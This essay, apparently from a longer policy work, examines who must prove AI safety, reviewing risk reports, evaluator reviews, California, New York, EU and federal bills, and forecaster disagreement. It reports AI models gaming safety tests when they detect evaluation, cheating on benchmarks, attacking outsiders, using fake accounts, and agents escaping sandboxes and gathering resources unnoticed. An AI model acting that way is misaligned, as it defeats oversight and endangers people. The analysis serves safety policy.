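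It is less clear whether suspicion changes behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, improving its performance if the stated purpose was right and worsening it if it was wrong.

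*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which describes a couple of days' work, reports that adding a single sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in one scenario from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's result because the sentence told the model that the benchmark measured how agents behave, which revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence. Both results suggest that a test loses much of its value once a model can work out what the testers are looking for. Newer models will probably be better at working this out.

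Test awareness also makes it hard to tell whether safety training has worked. When AISI and Anthropic recreated the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during AISI's testing, both found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of the test. The results support a safety case for the newer models only if the cause was better training.

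Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model appears to have thought its victims were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking it was in a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failed test should therefore lower confidence in a model considerably, even though a passed test should raise it only a little.

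Developers could get around the problem by collecting evidence that doesn't depend on how the model chooses to behave. *Affirmative safety* proposes a test for interpretability tools. Researchers would train two models to give identical answers, one because it follows instructions and the other because it thinks someone is watching, and the developer would have to identify which is which using only their internal activity. In 2024, interpretability research had produced nothing that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. The 29% figure is a sign of progress because the tools detected suspicion that the model had not written down, but that is much less than showing that a model has no dangerous goals.

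### The assessments that developers publish

Anthropic has published the most developed examples of something like a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) raises the rating for this kind of risk to "low".

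The August report bases its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, on eight claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. The argument relies heavily on the second claim, because Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned in this way. Anthropic supports that claim with experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes.

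To compare such a case with a numerical limit, a regulator has to know what probabilities the words stand for. "Very unlikely" misalignment that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to contain could fairly mean a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and a 70% chance that the safeguards work, which leaves a risk of 0.3%. The same words could also mean 5% and 55%, which leaves a risk of about 2.3%.

METR has reviewed several of these assessments with different amounts of access. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence for one model generally clear, but called for more analysis in places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the August report itself to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic's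 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings.

METR then examined the section on automated AI research, using a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This partial disagreement makes METR's agreement about the overall risk more credible.

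Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September that it was too early to talk about verification because the companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify. She said no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and she wants much more concrete evidence before anyone audits them. Under her approach, outside investigators would act more like scientists than like auditors checking a safety case. They would think of ways a model might be dangerous and look for ways to test whether it is.

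Her criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's August report, which makes structured claims. But a claim such as "expected harm is low" is hard to disprove. A claim that a monitor catches at least 95% of a described set of attacks would be much easier to check, and a safety case could be built from claims like that. Cotra adds that publishing the evidence would let competitors copy methods that work and let outsiders judge the evaluators. It would also bring in scientists who gain less from faster AI development than company employees do. Some evidence has to stay secret because it would help attackers, so outside reviewers will still need to see more than the public does.

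Many people inside the companies are less confident about safety than the published assessments suggest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cites more than two dozen sources who know about the internal debates. They said many employees at both companies no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others think the companies should stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it has new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even at a cost.

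The two dozen anonymous sources who talked to Axios may not be representative, since they may have come forward because they were worried. But they know about models that outsiders can't examine. Their accounts also don't necessarily contradict METR, which assessed the models of July, while Mills was writing in late November about the strongest models the companies then had. A safety case covers only the systems within its scope, so when models change this quickly it can be out of date within months.

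The decision to use a model internally also needs a safety case. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The August report covers an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to sell but used heavily for programming and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If companies respond to their employees' fears by keeping their strongest models to themselves, a rule that applied only at release would miss the most dangerous systems.

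### How hard the standard is to meet

Critics who say that a duty to show safety amounts to a ban are right about some limits and some models. The weak chatbot has a 1 in 20,000 risk from dangers that the experts missed. That is far above the limit of 1 in 10 million and five times the 1 in 100,000 suggested in *Affirmative safety*, but well below the 1 in 1,000 that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. The company might also meet the 1 in 100,000 limit if a second team of experts searched for dangers and found none.

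The standard is much harder to meet for a model strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a model has dangerous hidden goals, and a 5% chance that those goals would lead to catastrophe. Before any tests, the risk is 0.5%. The reasoning is the same as in the FBI's investigation of Bob. If the tests would catch nine such models out of ten, a pass cuts the risk to about 0.05%, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. If models detect the tests so often that only two out of ten would be caught, a pass cuts the risk to about 0.4%, which is above that limit. To meet a limit of 1 in 100,000, the tests would have to catch about 998 out of 1,000. No existing test for hidden goals is known to be close to that reliable.

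A regulator could set a limit of 1%, and the model would meet it even with the weak tests. But if companies released ten models a year, each with an independent risk of just under 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10% a year. The limit for each model therefore has to account for how many models there will be.

A duty to show safety may therefore be hard or impossible to meet, depending on how strict the limit on risk is and how much harm the model could do. Developers can meet a fairly strict limit for weak models with existing methods. For the most capable models, they can currently meet only limits that many people would consider far too loose for a risk of extinction.

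## Who must prove what in AI laws and bills

No American law written for frontier models requires developers to show that a model is safe before putting it on the market. The states with such laws mainly require developers to publish information. Two federal proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a dangerous model, but both would require the government to prove its case.

### Disclosure, justification and permission

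A law can impose three different duties on a developer. Under a *duty to disclose*, the developer must tell the public or an official what it knows about a model's risks and what precautions it takes. Under a *duty to justify*, it must explain why the risk is acceptable, and an official can reject the explanation. Under a *duty to obtain permission*, it must get an official's approval before proceeding.

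Suppose a company admits that it doesn't know whether its new model could escape control. If the law only requires disclosure, the company can publish the admission and release the model. If the law requires it to justify the release, it breaks the law by releasing the model, but the model stays available until an official acts. If it needs permission first, as the makers of drugs and reactors do, it can't release the model.

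A duty to disclose carries no burden of persuasion, because the company doesn't have to convince anyone. But the disclosed information can give other people evidence to meet their own burdens.

| Law or bill | Who acts first | What they must show | Who judges | If they show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047, early text** (California, superseded) | Developer, before training | It can "reasonably exclude" hazardous abilities | The developer, under penalty of perjury | It may train the model, but only with strict safeguards |
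| **SB 1047, final text** (vetoed in 2024) | Developer publishes a safety plan; the state must then prove any violation | More likely than not, the developer broke a duty such as taking reasonable care | A court | The model stays available |
| **SB 53** (California, in force) | Developer publishes a safety framework and reports | Nothing about how safe the model is, but its statements must not mislead | A court, if the state sues | The state can seek a fine |
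| **RAISE Act** (New York, starts January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | A court, if the state sues | The state can seek a fine |
| **EU AI Act**, most capable general-purpose models (in force) | Developer notifies the European Commission | It has assessed and reduced the risks; those who sign the code must justify what remains | The Commission, then the EU's courts | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model |
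| **Hawley-Blumenthal Act** (not enacted) | Developer submits the model for testing | It has cooperated with the tests | Department of Energy | It may not release the model |
| **FRONTIER Act, routine duties** (not enacted) | Developer | It follows its own safety framework; the largest must also have adequate safeguards | Outside auditors or licensed assessors | The government can seek a fine |
| **FRONTIER Act, emergency orders** (not enacted) | Commerce Secretary | "Adequate evidence" for the order | The Secretary, then a court that defers | The order lapses within 45 days |
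| **Anthropic's draft** (not introduced) | Commerce Department | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | A federal court that does not defer | The model stays available |

### How California and New York settled for disclosure

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. As introduced, the bill required a developer to consider, before training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, whether it could make a *positive safety determination*. A developer could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model.

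That is a demanding standard, but the developer itself judged whether it had met it. It certified the result to a new state agency, and the main check on wishful thinking was the threat of prosecution for perjury. The determination exempted the developer from other duties. A developer that couldn't make it could still train the model if it took precautions, including strong security and the ability to shut the model down, and could later release the model unless an unreasonable risk remained.

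Legislators weakened the bill over the following months. They dropped the determination, the new agency and the threat of perjury. They also replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance", the phrase used in reactor licensing, with one for "reasonable care". Reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, and a developer can meet it while having little confidence in what the model will do. The final text still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the state would have had the burden of proving a violation in court, and could have won penalties only if harm had happened or was imminent. The state therefore bore the burden of persuasion in the version that reached the governor, although SB 1047 is often remembered as a bill that made developers prove safety.

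Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that it could miss a small, dangerous model while regulating harmless uses of a large one, which might give the public a false sense of security. His objection was about which developers had duties under the bill, and it would have applied no matter who bore the burden of proof.

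A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A developer that passes the same computing threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law sets no limit on risk, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises to withhold any model above some danger level breaks the law if it releases such a model. The company writes the framework, however, so it can limit these obligations by promising little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs.

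New York, like California, considered making an unreasonable risk illegal in itself but ended up with duties to disclose. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislators had agreed to remove the ban and bring the rest closer to California's SB 53. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours and fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

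### Europe's duty to justify

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it must substantiate the argument, and the presumption stands if the Commission isn't convinced.

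The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. A company that signs it promises to proceed only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable, and to give the Commission's AI Office a report justifying that judgement. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show that it complies in some other adequate way.

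The developer must justify its decisions, but it chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need approval before release. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall a model. The Commission can demand extra safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

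### A test without a pass mark

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that failed to take part, or withheld information the department asked for, could not release its model. If it did, it would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

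The bill has no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done very badly in the tests. In effect, the company would bear only a burden of production, not a duty to obtain permission. The department would use what it learned to propose to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing. The bill went to a Senate committee and has not become law.

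### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the main federal proposal of 2026, began as part of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as still before a House committee. Even among the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee, none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

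The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require all developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such incidents include losing control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would presumably have had to report that its agents had escaped their sandboxes. But the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, and OpenAI's staff did not at first understand what they saw.

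Larger developers would also have to let outsiders examine their work, with the type of examination depending on the company's size, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. For a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, an auditor checks whether it follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. For one that has spent at least $10 billion, a licensed assessor also judges whether the safeguards are adequate. Both groups must meet revenue tests too. The bill calls safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is close to the reasoning behind the threshold formula, and it effectively gives the company a duty to justify its safeguards to a private assessor.

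The assessor loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it can show that it found the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Anyone who sues the assessor over a catastrophe must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless assessor could lose its licence without having to compensate the victims.

One provision bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current statement on file with the department. This is a duty to disclose rather than a duty to obtain permission, because the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

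### The power to stop a model

Under section 8 of the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk, both foreseeable and material, that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The procedure has four steps:

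1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer must first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to share the information behind the order and "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order".
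3. If the Secretary then makes a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and reasons, a final order can follow. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in court. (Until then, it can bring only constitutional claims.) A judge may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

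The government carries the burden at the hearing, as the sponsors say, but the model can already be suspended by then, before any written finding. The burden is also lighter than it sounds. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but federal contracting rules require it for suspending a company suspected of misconduct, and there it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a lower standard than more likely than not. The Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses runs the hearing, so the department that wants the order decides whether it has proved its case. A court later reviews whether the decision was reasonable, which is easier for the government to show than that it was correct.

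A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. If the Secretary takes no further action, the developer can go ahead, as drug makers could under the 1938 drug law when officials ran out of time.

The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as targets.

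### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to congressional offices. Given its June request, many AI safety advocates were surprised at how much weaker the bill was than the FRONTIER Act.

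The two proposals use the same figures from California law, 50 people and $1 billion, but differ in who has to be convinced. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department could not block a model itself and would have to petition a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model.

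Courts normally defer heavily to agencies on technical questions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Anthropic's draft would instead have a judge with no special knowledge of AI weigh the evidence afresh, and the model would stay available in the meantime.

The draft would require the court to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Hashim also reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. In terms of the threshold formula, the draft includes C but omits L. A balancing test should name both, although the omission may matter less than it seems, because a court that had just found an imminent risk of mass death would hardly ignore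 that risk.

The evaluators would not need a licence either. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That would weaken the department's case in court, since much of its evidence would come from those audits. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would therefore probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today.

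### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of his answer in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legal language, and did not include everything the company wanted. He argued that the power to block models is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should "apply a meaningful standard". But he accepted that the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". He promised to revise the wording on state laws and was open to changing the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds.

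Cimino compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that those dangers are ordinary, while mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that even under the workplace law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants officials to be able to take a model down first, with a quick court challenge afterwards.

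Mowshowitz is right about timing. Cimino's argument about abuse is a good reason for an independent judge, but it doesn't show that a model should stay in use until the judge has ruled.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The essay proposes five principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

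On 7 December, Anthropic's CEO spoke about the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read it. He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, and that the language on state laws was too broad. He also said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. His reported concessions did not cover the provision that matters most for the burden of proof, which would make the Commerce Department persuade a court.

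### Why a government should have to prove its case

*Due process* is the principle that a government must use fair procedures when it takes away someone's liberty or property. This principle supports Anthropic's side of the argument more strongly than many of the company's critics acknowledge.

One reason to put the burden on the government is that only officials know why they are acting. A company that had to prove its model posed no imminent danger of any kind would have to rebut every possible accusation. If the government has to make its case first, the company can answer a specific charge. The FRONTIER Act accordingly requires that an order describe the conduct that creates the risk and any steps the company could take to address it.

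Another reason is that officials can misuse a safety power against a company they dislike. Two government actions against Anthropic have raised this worry. The government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" to national security, and Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* reports that Anthropic won a preliminary victory against the label in federal court in March 2026. The Commerce Department also put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public and created a licensing regime without a law establishing one. The institute says that whether the decision was wise depends on whom one believes about the flaw that prompted it. A hearing where the government must produce its evidence is a good way to settle such a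 dispute.

Due process does not always require proof before action, though. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy food it considered rotten without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits, the Court said the procedure required depends on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much further safeguards would help, and what the government has at stake. If the government wrongly suspends a company's model for a month, the company can lose a great deal of money but still recover, while victims of a catastrophe may not recover.

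The standard of proof should also depend on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost $500 million. If the danger is a $1 billion accident, the smallest that either proposal covers, the suspension is worthwhile only if the accident is at least 50% likely. If the danger is an engineered pandemic that would do $10 trillion of harm, a probability of 0.005% is enough. A single standard for both would be too strict for the pandemic or too lax for the accident. The word "material" in the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary some room to treat a small chance of a huge disaster as sufficient, but the bill would be clearer if it directed the Secretary to weigh probability and magnitude, as it directs the assessors to.

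The case for putting the burden of proof on the government is stronger after a model is released than before. Once a product is on sale, customers and investors rely on it, and an official who singles out the company may have a bad motive. A rule that requires every developer to justify its model before release doesn't single out any company. A law could therefore put the burden on developers before release and on the government afterwards without being inconsistent.

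A law can require permission and still leave the burden of proof on the government. Maryland once required cinemas to get every film approved by a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that such a board must prove that a film is unprotected by the right to free speech, and must promptly either approve the film or go to court. Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is unsettled, but the procedure would work for AI either way. The Commerce Department could suspend a model at once for a few days, and would then have to convince an independent judge to extend the suspension. This would combine the speed of the FRONTIER Act with the neutral judge in Anthropic's draft.

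The government could meet such a burden only with evidence, which the critics of leaded petrol and ephedra mostly lacked. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by letting the department demand an assessor's full report and supporting materials, and by requiring an assessor who finds an imminent danger to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But only the very largest developers need an assessor. If a smaller company trained a dangerous model, the department would depend mostly on what the company chose to reveal, an annual audit in some cases, and reports of incidents that had already happened.

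## How the burden shifts as evidence arrives

Evidence about AI keeps arriving, so a burden of proof that nobody can meet today may be easy to meet in a few years. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the extinction-forecasting tournament the year before, tried to find out what evidence would change people's minds.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought 22 people together for eight weeks. Eleven were skeptics who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Participants argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median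 skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the policy response to AI, not to the skeptics' arguments.

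Each side could state the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Both sides expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic didn't expect this until 2450.

### What would have changed their minds

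Each group tended to treat its own expectation as the default. The skeptics thought many things would have to go wrong before everyone died, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for people to survive. One skeptic objected to risk assessments based on "thought experiments not evidence". A skeptic summarising the other side's best arguments wrote that the skeptics had "provided no convincing argument" for dismissing the idea that AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves.

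One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that the burden of proof falls on the concerned group because it predicts a break with history, and that this is why its arguments are so long. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length. If such an argument can't persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, he thought, it is probably not good enough. That is a fair warning, but its strength depends on how well those people forecast AI.

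The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Each crux below is about what happens by 2030. The estimates are group medians, which started at 0.1% for skeptics and 25% for the concerned group.

| If this happens by 2030 | Chance of it (skeptics / concerned) | Skeptics' new estimate of catastrophe | Concerned group's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
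| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to controlling AI's goals | 5% / 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

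The skeptics wanted to see demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group wanted to see progress on safety. Both groups would also change their views a lot if people like themselves did. The METR question was the best for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning its answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

One reason is that a forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%. If they thought the chance was 20%, the average would be at least 0.2%, and they should already have raised their estimate. A skeptic has to expect to stay a skeptic, but surprising evidence can still change their estimate a lot. The METR finding, for example,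 would multiply the median skeptic's odds of catastrophe by about ten.

The two groups would still disagree about the probability after that, but they might agree about what to do. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as needless restraint, the threshold for acting is exactly 1%. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

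### How the questions are resolving

Most of the cruxes don't resolve until 2030, so nobody can score the two groups' forecasts yet. AI has clearly solved new mathematical problems, but neither group expected that to change its estimate much. The METR question is harder to judge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained resources and went largely unnoticed for weeks, but they don't seem to meet the full description because OpenAI regained control.

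Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive model because it had sought power. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped its sandbox. People can disagree about whether the pause counts as disabling a model and whether the escape counts as seeking power.

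Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little progress, as the Mathematical Olympiad results showed. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the benchmark results that occurred. This weakens the argument that a case for concern must be poor if superforecasters reject it, but it doesn't show that the concerned group was right about catastrophe.

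### The evidence dilemma

If governments wait until 2030 for strong evidence of who was right, they may have no time left to act, but if they act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove needless or ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, calls this the *evidence dilemma*. It arises because AI improves faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks, as One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains.

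The threshold formula can also cover waiting. Suppose a regulator can restrain a system now, at cost C, or wait a year for evidence that will settle whether the danger is real. Let q be the chance that the evidence arrives too late to prevent the catastrophe, given that the danger is real. As before, p is the probability that the danger is real, and L is the loss from the catastrophe minus C.

If she acts now, she pays C whatever the truth is. If she waits and the danger is not real, she pays nothing. If she waits and it is real, she pays C when the evidence comes in time and C + L when it doesn't, which averages C + qL. So she should act now when p(C + qL) is greater than C, or:

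p > C / (C + qL)

If a catastrophe is again 99 times as bad as needless restraint, and the evidence is certain to come too late, the threshold is 1%, as it was without the option of waiting. If the chance that it comes too late is 20%, the threshold is about 5%. If the chance is only 1%, she should wait unless the danger is more likely than not.

People who agree about p can therefore disagree about when to act because they disagree about q. Many skeptics expect dangers to become obvious while there is still time to fix them. Proponents expect less warning, and OpenAI's experience partly supports them, since staff saw some of the agents' activity weeks before the break-in without understanding it. The formula also makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that a year of evidence will settle the question, which it probably wouldn't with today's tests.

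### Agreeing in advance what would count

People who disagree about the risk can still agree on what to do if a particular event occurs. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have stated safeguards in place, or to stop, if a model shows a stated ability. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in a 2024 paper. Open Philanthropy notes that the approach suits people with different beliefs about AI progress, because the measures apply only after a model passes a threshold.

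The METR crux shows why. If a developer promised to stop training larger models after such a finding, the median skeptic would see a 1% chance of the promise taking effect, and the median concerned participant a 25% chance. The skeptic would give up very little, and the concerned participant would gain protection in the cases they worry about. Sixteen AI companies signed commitments of roughly this kind at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

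Company policies often set a threshold for a model's weapons-related capabilities. One example, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a model's ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company can test for this by asking novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing their results.

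In May 2025 Anthropic applied a threshold like this to Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had passed the threshold, but because it couldn't rule that out, it released the model with stricter safeguards, including filters to block help with such weapons and better protection against theft.

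The wording of a policy's "if" condition determines which side loses when test results are unclear. Miotti and Wasil objected to policies that let a company proceed until tests *show* a danger. Anthropic's decision avoided this objection because the company added safeguards when its tests could not *rule out* a dangerous ability, and so accepted the burden of persuasion.

### How if-then commitments fail

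A vague trigger lets people disagree about whether the "if" condition has been met. Another of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its November 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model had met the threshold. Employees who use a model heavily are worth asking, but their employer had a large stake in the answer. Outsiders can reach a different view, as METR did about Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

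A company can also move the threshold or weaken the safeguard. About a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protecting the model from sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, even if no other company stopped. Its leaders argued that stopping would achieve little if rivals carried on.

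That argument is reasonable, and companies should be able to correct thresholds as they learn more. But a promise that the company can rewrite when keeping it becomes expensive doesn't reassure anyone who already doubted the company. The promise would be more credible if changes applied only to later models or needed approval from someone outside the company.

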